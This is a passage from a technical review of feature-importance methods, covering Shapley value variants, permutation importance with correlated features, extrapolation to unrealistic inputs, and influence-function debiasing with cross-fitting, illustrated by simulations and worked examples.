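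The study compared eight versions of Shapley values in a blinded, randomized design in which the same people worked under different conditions. For each case, participants saw a model's risk score, the raw data and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They judged the case "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The chart format was the same for all eight versions, so only the Shapley values could cause differences between them.

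The table gives the results for three versions. The joint-marginal version, despite its name, draws each missing feature independently and so removes all dependence. The accuracy and confidence columns give odds ratios relative to no explanation, and the clarity column gives them relative to the average explanation. The time column gives the median review time as a multiple of the time without an explanation. The 95% intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

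| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) |
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) | 1.05 (0.97–1.13) |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. All eight estimates for confidence were above 1, and the interval excluded 1 for four versions, including the conditional one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage automation bias, in which people trust a system more without making better decisions. Participants found the joint-marginal version the clearest, even though it accounts least for how features are related.

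The accuracy intervals are too wide to rule out useful effects. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the interval for the conditional version would run from about 73% to 85%. The study also compared each version only with the control, so it doesn't establish that conditional scores raise confidence more than marginal ones do.

The conditional scores were also rough approximations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues sampled the missing features from 100 background cases, giving more weight to cases close to the one under review. The fraud data have 54 features, so even the closest of the 100 cases may not be very similar to the one under review. To produce scores quickly, they trained neural networks to predict them. For the conditional version, the network picked the same top feature as the slower calculation only 63% of the time on average, compared with 80% for the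 marginal version. Participants may therefore have been reacting partly to errors in the scores.

A larger limitation is that participants made the same kind of decision in every task: they judged whether a case was risky when they already had the model's risk score. Nobody had to advise an applicant, find out whether a model used a protected attribute or identify what drove an outcome. The study is good evidence that explanations can raise confidence without improving risk judgments, but it can't show which expectation is better for the purposes Chen and colleagues had in mind.

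### Tests with a known answer

To settle the matter, researchers would need to score users on tasks that have a known right answer for each question. Ewald and colleagues report that existing comparisons of global importance methods don't separate the questions. Their own simulation separates them, but it doesn't involve human users. In it, the outcome is $X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5$ plus noise, $X_3$ is nearly a copy of $X_4$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are near-copies of each other that are unrelated to the outcome.

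Only $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ predict the outcome on their own, and models trained on one feature at a time identified all three. Free permutation of a fitted linear model missed $X_3$. It also flagged $X_1$ and $X_2$, because the model contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which almost cancels out in real cases. This result is wrong about which features predict the outcome on their own, but it correctly shows that the model uses $X_1$ and $X_2$.

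Even in a simulation, it takes care to work out which features add information. Here $X_5$ does once all the other features are known, and $X_4$ adds a little too, since leaving it out would raise the lowest achievable squared error from 0.01 to about 0.03. Ewald and colleagues say that only $X_5$ adds information.

An experiment with people could also use simulated models and populations. Participants would see one kind of score and then say which change would get an applicant approved, whether the model uses a protected attribute, whether that attribute predicts the decisions, or which features produce the outcome. If Chen and colleagues are right, marginal scores should help most with whether the model uses the attribute, and conditional scores with whether the attribute predicts the decisions. If one kind of score worked best for every question, the choice would not depend on the application.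 If participants did equally well with any kind, the choice would matter much less to users than to researchers.

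## Predictions at input combinations that do not occur

Computing a marginal expectation or a free permutation score requires evaluating the model at combinations of inputs that may never occur. If a medical model uses age and height, shuffling the height column can pair a toddler's age with a height of 180 centimeters. No training case constrained the model's predictions for such combinations, but those predictions count toward the score as much as any others.

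Predicting at these combinations can cause two problems, which researchers often treat as one. The first is extrapolation error. If a combination is rare but possible, the regression function has a value there, but the fitted model may get it wrong. More data would reduce this error. The second problem is that the combination may be impossible, in which case the regression function has no value there and more data cannot help. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a feature called DENS, which astronomers calculate from SIZE, WIDTH and LENGTH. Shuffling DENS alone gives rows in which it is inconsistent with those three features. The paper calls the result extrapolation, although such rows have no true outcome to predict.

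### Inflated scores for correlated features

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, measured the extrapolation error in a simulation with a known regression function:

$$\mu_0(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10}.$$

Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and all were independent except $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. The experiment fitted a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression to 2,000 generated cases, and was repeated 50 times. For a linear function, free permutation importance depends only on a feature's coefficient and variance, so the first five features should be equally important at any correlation.

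Without correlation, $X_1$ to $X_5$ tied for all three kinds of model. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, and often above $X_9$, which has a larger coefficient. The linear regressions kept the correct order. In another version, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. Larger samples removed the inflation when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. With rank 1 as the least important feature, the average ranks of $X_1$ and $X_2$ never fell below 5 under strong correlation, although their true rank was 4.

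A smaller simulation shows why forests fail. The outcome is $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is irrelevant but closely correlated with $X_1$, so the data lie along a diagonal. Shuffling $X_2$ moves many cases into the two empty corners. A tree leaf that covers an empty corner also contains training cases from one end of the diagonal, where both features are high or both are low. The forest's prediction in the corner therefore mixes the two ends and changes with $X_2$. Neural networks fail differently, because their predictions away from the data vary widely from one trained network to the next.

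In the running example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_3$ and the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.8. After a free shuffle of $X_1$, about 19% of the pairs $(X_1, X_2)$ lie outside the ellipse that contains 99% of the real pairs, and they contribute about 55% of $X_1$'s score of 8. A fitted model could be perfect inside the ellipse but predict $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ outside it, roughly as a random forest would by averaging predictions from the two ends of the diagonal. Its mean squared error on real cases would be only 0.02 above the minimum, so ordinary testing would hardly reveal the flaw. Yet free shuffling would give $X_2$ a score of about 1.24, although $f$ does not depend on it, and would lower the score of $X_1$ to about 4.7.

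*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats the ten-feature simulation with other software and finds inflated scores for forests but not for neural networks. It compares every score with twice the total Sobol index. For $X_1$, this benchmark drops from about 0.17 to 0.03 when the correlation rises to 0.9. Even the nearly perfect linear model's score for $X_1$ doesn't match the benchmark, because free permutation has a different target, so only the forest's further inflation is extrapolation error.

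Linear regression isn't reliable in general either; it did well in these simulations because the true function was linear. Borgonovo and colleagues also fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to the Boston housing data, which cover 506 neighborhoods. It explained about 92% of the variance on test data, more than the neural network or the random forest. But the free permutation importance of one feature, the share of land zoned for large lots, was about 220, although the outcome's variance was 84. A conditional shuffle gave 0.72, and a second method that preserves the dependence gave 54. In theory, both methods estimate the same quantity, so at least one estimate was far off.

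SHAP values for the regression were just as extreme. In one case, with an actual price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0, the property tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. One of the predictions used to compute that value was about −1,000. The forest was the least affected of the three models here, although it was the most affected in the simulation.

### Remedies that change the target

Hooker and colleagues tested four alternatives:

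- draw the feature from its distribution given the others, and keep the model;
- drop the feature and retrain;
- shuffle the feature freely and retrain;
- draw the feature conditionally and retrain.

All four gave the same ranking for all three kinds of model, apart from simulation noise. All four also lowered the importance of $X_1$ and $X_2$ when the two were correlated, because under squared error they all estimate the total Sobol index, up to a factor of two. They therefore remove the extrapolation by estimating a different quantity, and their scores do not reflect the coefficients, which are the same at any correlation.

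Hooker and colleagues consider the last alternative essentially the gold standard, because retraining after a free shuffle can produce false discoveries. They added noise features that were correlated with the real ones but carried no further information about the outcome. When they tested these features by free shuffling and retraining, they got false positives far more often than the intended 5% of the time, whereas with conditional draws the rate was close to 5%.

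Conditional methods also have practical limits. One method shuffles a feature only within groups of cases that have similar values of the other features. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that with many features, each group must span a wide range of values to contain enough cases, so the shuffle may still produce unrealistic rows. *TRIP* (2025), which presents a test for biased importance scores, reports that a conditional method for random forests works for up to about 500 cases but requires too much computation for larger samples.

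Another option is to change a feature only slightly, which keeps the inputs close to the data. Borgonovo and colleagues moved each feature to the edges of a narrow interval around its actual value and averaged the squared slope of the predictions. In the ten-feature simulation, the first five features tied even at a correlation of 0.9, as their equal coefficients would suggest. A second index based on the same small steps ranked the features poorly. Small steps can also miss a large effect, such as a jump at a threshold between clusters of data.

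### What permutation importance converges to

Free permutation can surprise users even when the model makes no extrapolation error. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, worked out what the permutation importance of a forest converges to as the sample grows. They assume that every combination of inputs is reasonably common, so the forest's predictions approach the regression function everywhere. The importance of feature $j$ then approaches

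$$E\big[(\mu_0(X) - \mu_0(X_j', X_{-j}))^2\big],$$

where $X_j'$ is an independent draw of the feature. Once $X_{-j}$ is known, the two predictions inside the square are independent. The mean squared difference of two independent quantities is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference of their means, which gives three terms:

$$\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_0(X) \mid X_{-j})\big]}_{\text{total Sobol index}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_0(X_j', X_{-j}) \mid X_{-j})\big]}_{\text{marginal total Sobol index}} + \underbrace{E\big[(E[\mu_0(X) \mid X_{-j}] - E[\mu_0(X_j', X_{-j}) \mid X_{-j}])^2\big]}_{\text{shift in the average prediction}}.$$

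The marginal total Sobol index equals Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated score. The shift measures how much the shuffle changes the average prediction for given values of the other features. It is zero when the features are independent and grows with dependence.

The table gives the terms for $X_1$ in the running example and in a model with an interaction. Gaussian features violate the assumption that all combinations are reasonably common, so a real forest might not reach these limits. The three terms still add up as shown.

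| Regression function | Correlation | Total Sobol index | Marginal total Sobol index | Shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + x_3$ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| $2x_1 + x_3$ | 0.8 | 1.44 | 4 | 2.56 | 8 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.92 | 3.28 |

For $2x_1 + x_3$, the shift increases by exactly as much as the total Sobol index decreases, so correlation does not change the sum. Bénard and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the regression function is additive. With the interaction, permutation importance rises from 2 to 3.28 as the correlation grows, while the information that only $X_1$ provides falls from 1 to 0.36.

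The result also depends on the software. Most packages compute the error of the shuffled predictions in a way that keeps all three terms. One version in randomForestSRC first averages the shuffled predictions over many trees, each with its own shuffle, which removes the middle term. For $x_1x_2 + 1.4x_3$ with a correlation of 0.8 between $X_1$ and $X_2$, the usual version gives $X_1$ an importance of 3.28 and $X_3$ an importance of 3.92. The averaged version gives them 2.28 and 1.96, which reverses their order. Bénard and colleagues report that people use the versions interchangeably.

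Reyero Lobo and colleagues regard only the total Sobol index as desirable. Bénard and colleagues agree for analysts who want a small set of predictive features, but they also find permutation importance "quite relevant" for ranking all the influential features when there are no interactions. The other two terms belong to a different target, so they are not errors in themselves.

### Three models that agree on every possible input

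*On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) examines impossible inputs using a piecewise linear function whose slope changes at zero. $X_1$ is standard Gaussian, and $X_2$ is 1 when $X_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so $X_1$ is never negative when $X_2 = 1$ or positive when $X_2 = 0$. The model is $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \beta_{12}x_1x_2$.

With $\beta_0 = 0$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_{12} = 2$, the slope is 1 below zero and 3 above. An analyst might fit the formula itself, a detailed tree that splits on $X_2$ first, or a detailed tree that never uses $X_2$. All three can give the same predictions on every input that can occur. The table shows explanations of the prediction for $x = (-2, 0)$, which is −2 compared with an average of 0.80. The explanations for the first two models use Rozenfeld's formulas.

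| Fitted model | Prediction at the impossible input $(-2, 1)$ | Marginal score of $X_1$ | Marginal score of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −6 | −3.40 | 0.60 |
| Tree that splits on $X_2$ first | 0 | −1.70 | −1.10 |
| Tree that never uses $X_2$ | −2 | −2.80 | 0 |

The marginal score of $X_2$ is positive, negative or zero, depending only on predictions that cannot be checked against data. The conditional scores are −2.00 and −0.80 for all three models. If the goal is to learn about the outcome, it makes no sense to ask which row of marginal scores is right.

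### Restricting the average to realistic inputs

Rozenfeld still prefers marginal to conditional averaging, and proposes computing it separately within groups where all the input combinations occur. In the example, one group has the cases with positive $X_1$ and the other has those with negative $X_1$. The average prediction differs between the groups, and Rozenfeld assigns that difference to whichever feature causes the other.

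Rozenfeld applied the method to about 680,000 French motor insurance policies. Drivers aged 18 to 23 tend to have a claims-history score near 100 and rarely have the scores near 50 that are typical of older drivers. Standard marginal averaging compares each driver with drivers of all ages, whereas Rozenfeld compared each driver only with others of the same age. This raised the Shapley values of the claims-history score for older drivers and lowered them for younger ones, while most other features changed little. But averaging over drivers of the same age conditions on age, and in the example with the bent line the method gives the same results as asymmetric conditional Shapley values. Because this changes the quantity being estimated, the differences don't show how much extrapolation had distorted the standard Shapley values.

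Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, stay closer to the marginal expectation. Blöbaum and Minorics also co-wrote the paper with Janzing that defended it. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in \mathcal Z\big],$$

where $\mathcal Z$ is a region of realistic inputs. When the intervention is on the algorithm's inputs, this means drawing the missing features as usual, discarding any combination outside $\mathcal Z$, and averaging the rest. The analyst might define $\mathcal Z$ as the smallest region that holds 99.9% of the data, or train a classifier to recognize realistic rows. Either is easier than estimating a conditional distribution for every subset of features. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside the region, their values of $v(S)$ also differ by at most $\delta$, however much the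 models disagree elsewhere.

To test this, they took two features with correlation 0.85 and the model $f = x_1$, then added $5x_2$ to the model outside the region. For the altered model, ManifoldShap ranked $X_2$ first in about 10% of 500 cases, compared with more than half without the restriction. For the original model, however, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature $X_2$ first in 4% of cases, while the unrestricted version never did.

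That 4% comes from the restriction, because discarding unrealistic combinations restores part of the dependence between known and missing features. In Janzing and colleagues' example, two binary features are always equal and the model is $f = x_1$. If $X_2 = 1$ is known, the restriction discards every draw with $X_1 = 0$ as impossible, so $v$ rises to 1. Each feature then gets ¼, as with conditional scores. A larger region brings the scores closer to the marginal ones but includes more doubtful predictions. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave the size of the region to the analyst.

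### Why odd inputs can matter

None of this is an error for someone who wants to know what a deployed model computes, because the model has an output at every input. Hooker and colleagues call this use a "model audit" and distinguish it from their own concern, the unknown true function. The Boston regression would predict a price of −1,000 if someone entered certain combinations of inputs. The three models in the last table are different functions, and marginal scores correctly show that they use $X_2$ differently.

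Such combinations can occur after deployment. A clerk may mistype an age, or a broken sensor may send the same reading all day. A lender may expand into a country where income and neighborhood are less closely related, and applicants may change one feature because they know the model rewards it. A model that works only when two inputs vary together would fail in these cases. Conditional scores computed on the old data can't reveal this weakness, because they are the same for any two models that make the same predictions on those data. A developer can build a model whose predictions on unrealistic inputs cause explanation methods to misrepresent how it treats realistic ones, which gives an auditor another reason to examine its predictions on both kinds of input.

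This argument supports querying the model at odd inputs, but it doesn't establish that marginal averaging is the best way to choose them. Marginal averaging weights combinations as if the known and missing features were independent, which rarely predicts well what inputs the model will receive. Someone worried about mistyped ages would learn more by introducing typical typing errors into the ages and checking how the predictions change. A marginal score also combines predictions at realistic and unrealistic inputs into one number, so a user who sees a tax score of 448 can't tell which predictions produced it.

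### Evidence that extrapolation changed a ranking

Free and conditional scores can rank features differently even for a perfect model, so a difference between them is not enough to show extrapolation error. Hooker and colleagues' example with real data relies on such a difference. They trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under free permutation but low when they shuffled it and retrained the model. They warn that an analyst using the first ranking might have kept temperature and discarded the year. But the data also include a "feels-like" temperature, which could replace the actual one after retraining, so the ranking could have changed without any extrapolation error.

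To get better evidence while keeping the target fixed, an analyst could take the real feature rows, generate outcomes from a known function that resembles the fitted model, and train the same kind of model on them. If free permutation ranks the features differently for the new model than for the known function, the difference comes from errors in the new model. Checking the new model's accuracy on realistic rows would show whether those errors occur mainly at unrealistic feature combinations.

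The analyst could also train several kinds of model that make nearly the same predictions on held-out cases. If their marginal rankings differ, the difference must come mostly from their predictions at unrealistic inputs. Similar rankings are weaker evidence that those predictions have little effect, because the models may extrapolate in the same way, especially if they are all forests.

Borgonovo and colleagues suggest plotting the distribution of predictions before and after the shuffle. For the Boston regression, free shuffling produced a long tail of extreme predictions, which disappeared with the conditional shuffle. The plot is a quick check for models that can produce extreme values. It is much less useful for random forests, whose predictions are averages of training outcomes and so always stay within the range of those outcomes.

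The most direct evidence would be real outcomes at the rare combinations, from an experiment or a targeted sample. Impossible combinations have no outcomes to collect, so if the ranking depends on them, the analyst can report the ranking as a description of one fitted model, but not as a finding about the outcome.

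## How influence functions correct an estimate, and where input dependence enters

When an importance score describes the regression function $\mu_0$, influence functions can remove most of the error from estimating $\mu_0$, and they give a standard error for the score. Statisticians developed the method largely for other problems, such as estimating the average effect of a medical treatment, but the same mathematics applies to feature importance.

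The simplest case has a binary feature $X_1$ and one or more other features $X_2$. The target is

$$\theta = E\big[\mu_0(1, X_2)\big],$$

the marginal expectation when $X_1$ is known to be 1. If $X_1 = 1$ means that a patient took a drug, $\theta$ is the average outcome if every patient took it, provided that $X_2$ includes everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, uses this target as the main example, and points out that the statistical results hold whether or not the causal reading does.

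### The error in a plug-in estimate

The obvious way to estimate $\theta$ is to fit a model $\hat\mu$, set $X_1$ to 1 in every row of the data, and average the predictions. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. If the analyst fits $\hat\mu$ on separate data, the bias of the estimate is

$$E\big[\hat\mu(1, X_2) - \mu_0(1, X_2)\big],$$

the model's average error over the population. Errors in opposite directions could cancel, but machine-learning methods usually leave some systematic error, because they smooth or shrink their predictions to make them less variable. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, call the effect on the final estimate regularization bias.

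This bias matters because it shrinks slowly. With $n$ observations, the standard error of an average is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, while the error of a flexible model often shrinks only at about $n^{-1/4}$. For 10,000 observations these rates are 0.01 and 0.1, so the bias could be ten times the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval around the plug-in estimate would then almost never contain $\theta$. With a million observations, the ratio could exceed 30.

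Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both binary, with each value equally common, and agree in 90% of cases. The regression function is $\mu_0(x) = 2x_1$, so $\theta = 2$. Only 5% of cases have $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0$. A model that shrinks its predictions toward the overall average of 1, especially where data are scarce, might predict 1.5 for that combination and 1.9 when both features are 1. The plug-in estimate is the average of these two predictions, 1.7.

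### Deriving the correction

To define the influence function, imagine adding to the population a tiny extra share of cases identical to one observation. The influence function gives the rate at which the target changes as that share grows. For the mean of $Y$, it is $Y - E[Y]$. For the mean of $Y$ in the subgroup with $X = x$, it is

$$\frac{1(X = x)}{P(X = x)}\,\big\{Y - E[Y \mid X = x]\big\},$$

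where $1(X = x)$ equals 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. An observation outside the subgroup has no effect on its mean. An observation inside a small subgroup has a large effect, because there are few others to outweigh it.

Influence functions follow the ordinary rules for derivatives, including the product rule. Kennedy uses this to derive the influence function of $\theta$ in four lines, where the general method takes about two pages. Treat $X_2$ as discrete, with probabilities $p(x_2)$, so that $\theta = \sum_{x_2} \mu_0(1, x_2)\,p(x_2)$. Each term is a product of a subgroup mean and a probability, so the product rule gives

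$$\mathrm{IF}(\theta) = \sum_{x_2}\left[\frac{1(X_1 = 1, X_2 = x_2)}{P(X_1 = 1, X_2 = x_2)}\big\{Y - \mu_0(1, x_2)\big\}\,p(x_2) + \mu_0(1, x_2)\big\{1(X_2 = x_2) - p(x_2)\big\}\right].$$

Only the term for the observation's own value of $X_2$ survives the indicators. Write $\pi(x_2)$ for the probability that $X_1 = 1$ given $X_2 = x_2$. Since $p(x_2)/P(X_1 = 1, X_2 = x_2) = 1/\pi(x_2)$, the sum becomes

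$$\mathrm{IF}(\theta) = \frac{X_1}{\pi(X_2)}\big\{Y - \mu_0(1, X_2)\big\} + \mu_0(1, X_2) - \theta.$$

Renson, Montoya and colleagues (2025) stress in *Pulling back the curtain* that this shortcut yields only a candidate formula, which still needs checking. Here the formula is correct, and it also holds when $X_2$ is continuous.

At the true distribution, the influence function averages to zero. If the analyst computes it with the estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi$ instead, its average over the data is generally not zero, and that average estimates how far the plug-in estimate is below the target. Adding it to the plug-in estimate gives the one-step estimator:

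$$\hat\theta = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left[\hat\mu(1, X_{2i}) + \frac{X_{1i}}{\hat\pi(X_{2i})}\big\{Y_i - \hat\mu(1, X_{2i})\big\}\right].$$

The second term uses the residuals of cases with $X_1 = 1$ to measure the error in the predictions. In the example, 90% of these cases have $X_2 = 1$, compared with half of all cases, so they don't represent the whole population. Dividing by $\pi$ corrects the imbalance by giving a weight of 10 to cases with $X_2 = 0$ and about 1.1 to cases with $X_2 = 1$. The average correction is then $\tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(0.1) = 0.3$, which raises the estimate from 1.7 to the correct value of 2.

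Fisher and Kennedy (2019), in *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions*, explain the correction with a graph. A path of distributions leads from the estimated one to the true one, and a curve shows the target's value along the path. The analyst knows the curve's height at the estimated end and can estimate its slope there from the data. The one-step estimator follows the tangent line to the other end, much as Newton's method uses a linear approximation to solve an equation. Some error remains because the tangent line misses the curvature. Nabi's (2026) tutorial, *Semiparametric Efficiency Theory as Differential Calculus on a Space of Probability Distributions*, likewise describes the influence function as the gradient of the target.

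### A product of two errors

For given estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi$, the remaining bias is

$$E\left[\left(\frac{\pi(X_2)}{\hat\pi(X_2)} - 1\right)\big(\mu_0(1, X_2) - \hat\mu(1, X_2)\big)\right].$$

Suppose the analyst in the example estimates $\pi(0)$ as 0.125 instead of 0.1 and gets $\pi(1)$ right. The weight on cases with $X_2 = 0$ is then 8 instead of 10, or 20% too small. The prediction for those cases is too low by 0.5, and they make up half the population, so the remaining bias is $-0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.05$, compared with −0.3 for the plug-in estimate. Halving both the error in the weight and the error in the prediction would cut the remaining bias to a quarter, −0.0125.

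The functions $\mu_0$ and $\pi$ are called nuisance functions because the analyst has to estimate them but isn't interested in them for their own sake. Ahrens and colleagues use the term Neyman orthogonality for the property that small errors in the nuisance functions have no first-order effect on the estimate. If $\mu_0$ has a small error $\Delta(X_2)$ and $\pi$ is correct, the average prediction changes by $E[\Delta(X_2)]$ and the average correction changes by $-E[\Delta(X_2)X_1/\pi(X_2)]$. These changes cancel because $X_1/\pi(X_2)$ averages to 1 at every value of $X_2$. An error in $\pi$ alone has no effect either, because it only reweights residuals that average to zero.

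A valid confidence interval requires the remaining bias to be small compared with $n^{-1/2}$. This holds if the errors of $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi$ both shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ and the estimated probabilities stay away from zero. One error can shrink more slowly if the other shrinks fast enough to compensate. The estimate is then approximately normal in large samples, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the estimated influence function divided by $\sqrt n$. Without further assumptions, no other estimator can do reliably better in large samples.

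*Causal inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures* (2024) tests the rate condition for a related target by adding noise of size $n^{-r}$ to the true nuisance functions. The corrected estimator performed almost optimally once $r$ reached 0.25, but the plug-in estimator needed an $r$ of about 0.5, which is realistic only for a correctly specified parametric model.

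Even a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ can be impossible to achieve. According to Kennedy, the best possible methods achieve it if the number of derivatives of the function exceeds half the number of features. For a function with 5 derivatives and 50 features, the best rate is $n^{-1/12}$, so halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. Faster rates can be possible if the function has a simpler structure, such as depending on only a few features. But Ahrens and colleagues warn that the guarantees for popular methods often depend on strong assumptions and special tuning, and may not apply to off-the-shelf software. Importance studies often have dozens of features, so a corrected score may be more accurate than a plug-in score but still have an unreliable confidence interval.

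### Cross-fitting

The argument so far assumes that the analyst fits the nuisance functions and computes the correction on separate data. If the analyst uses the same rows for both, the correction can fail. For example, a model that reproduces every training outcome exactly has residuals of zero on those rows, so the correction is zero however badly the model predicts new cases.

Cross-fitting avoids this without wasting data. The analyst splits the rows into, say, five parts, fits $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi$ on four of them, and uses those fits to compute the terms of the one-step estimator for the fifth. The analyst repeats this with each part held out in turn, then averages the terms over all the rows. Kennedy shows that, apart from the product bias, errors in the fits then add only negligible noise, as long as the fits converge to the truth, however slowly. Older theory instead limited how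 complex the fitted models could be, which may rule out random forests.

Ahrens and colleagues tested the correction and cross-fitting in a simulation based on 9,915 US households. They estimated the average effect of eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan on a household's financial assets, $E[\mu_0(1, X_2)] - E[\mu_0(0, X_2)]$. The true effect was about \$6,889. They used random forests to estimate the nuisance functions, and the table gives averages over 10,000 runs.

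| Estimator | Cross-fitting | Bias | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | No | \$644 | 81.5% |
| Plug-in | Yes | \$595 | 83.4% |
| One-step | No | \$142 | 91.1% |
| One-step | Yes | \$47 | 94.5% |

The correction accounted for most of the improvement. The plug-in intervals also had an unfair advantage, because Ahrens and colleagues built them from the actual spread of the estimates across runs, which a real analyst couldn't observe.

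Cross-fitting can matter much more than it did here. In another of their simulations, boosted trees were trained on 1,000 cases with 200 predictors, only 6 of which were useful. Although the formula was Neyman orthogonal, the intervals never contained the true value without cross-fitting, compared with 96% of runs when cross-fitting was used.

The result also depends slightly on how the rows are split. When Ahrens and colleagues estimated the effect of a hospital stay on medical spending, five random splits gave estimates from \$3,204 to \$3,486, a range of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure with several splits and reporting the median.

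### Two meanings of double robustness

The product formula implies that the bias disappears in large samples if either $\hat\mu$ or $\hat\pi$ converges to the truth, which is the traditional meaning of "doubly robust". *Deepening the Understanding of Double Robustness Geometrically* (2024) distinguishes two stronger properties, which concern the estimate's distribution and therefore its confidence intervals. In model double robustness, the estimate is approximately normal if either of two parametric models is correct. In rate double robustness, it is approximately normal if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Some work on feature importance also uses "doubly robust" for a property that holds only when a feature's true importance is zero.

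The distinction matters when the analyst uses machine learning. Suppose that in the example the prediction for $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0$ stays 0.5 too low no matter how much data there is, while the error in $\hat\pi$ shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/4}$. The estimate still converges to 2, but its bias shrinks only at the rate $n^{-1/4}$, so the confidence intervals eventually miss the target. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) describes estimators that still give valid intervals in this situation under additional assumptions about the data. Without such assumptions, the product condition can't be improved. Fisher and Kennedy say the faster convergence is arguably a greater benefit than needing only one of the two estimates to be consistent.

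If both estimates are badly wrong, the correction can make the result worse. Suppose the analyst estimates $\pi(0)$ as 0.04 instead of 0.1, so cases with $X_2 = 0$ get a weight of 25 instead of 10. The corrected estimate averages 2.375, which is further from the true value of 2 than the plug-in estimate of 1.7. *Rescuing double robustness* (2025) calls this failure "double fragility".

### The cost of dependence

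The large-sample variance of $\sqrt n\,\hat\theta$ is the variance of the influence function. If the noise in $Y$ has variance $\sigma^2$ for every combination of features, this equals

$$\sigma^2\,E\left[\frac{1}{\pi(X_2)}\right] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mu_0(1, X_2)\big).$$

The second term depends only on the distribution of $X_2$, so dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$ affects only the first, which comes from the noise. For two balanced binary features that agree with probability $q$, the noise term is

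$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(\frac1q + \frac1{1-q}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2q(1-q)}.$$

The conditional expectation $E[Y \mid X_1 = 1]$ is much easier to estimate because it is a subgroup mean. The analyst averages $Y$ over the cases with $X_1 = 1$ and needs neither $\hat\mu$ nor $\hat\pi$. The noise term is $\sigma^2/P(X_1 = 1) = 2\sigma^2$, regardless of how strongly the inputs depend on each other.

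| Probability that the features agree | Share of cases with $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 0$ | Weight on each such case | Noise term, marginal | Noise term, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 2 | $2\sigma^2$ | $2\sigma^2$ |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10 | $5.6\sigma^2$ | $2\sigma^2$ |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 100 | $50.5\sigma^2$ | $2\sigma^2$ |

Half of the weight in the marginal expectation falls on cases with $X_2 = 0$. When the features agree 99% of the time, a sample of 1,000 has only about five cases with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0$ from which to estimate that half. Reducing the noise to its level under independent features would take about 25 times as many observations. An analyst who knew that $\mu_0$ was additive could also use the other combinations of feature values, but this would only reduce the noise term from $50.5\sigma^2$ to about $26\sigma^2$.

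Dependence also increases the bias, because models tend to be least accurate where data are scarce. Hooker and colleagues showed this in simulations for free permutation importance, and Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, found the same problem with a more complicated regression function that includes interactions. Hines (2022), in *Assumption-Lean Inference for Causal and Statistical Questions*, recommends less ambitious targets, which involve conditions closer to those that produced the data and so can often be estimated more precisely. This is sensible if the new target still addresses the user's question, but replacing a marginal target with a conditional one often changes the question.

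### Squared loss needs no correction

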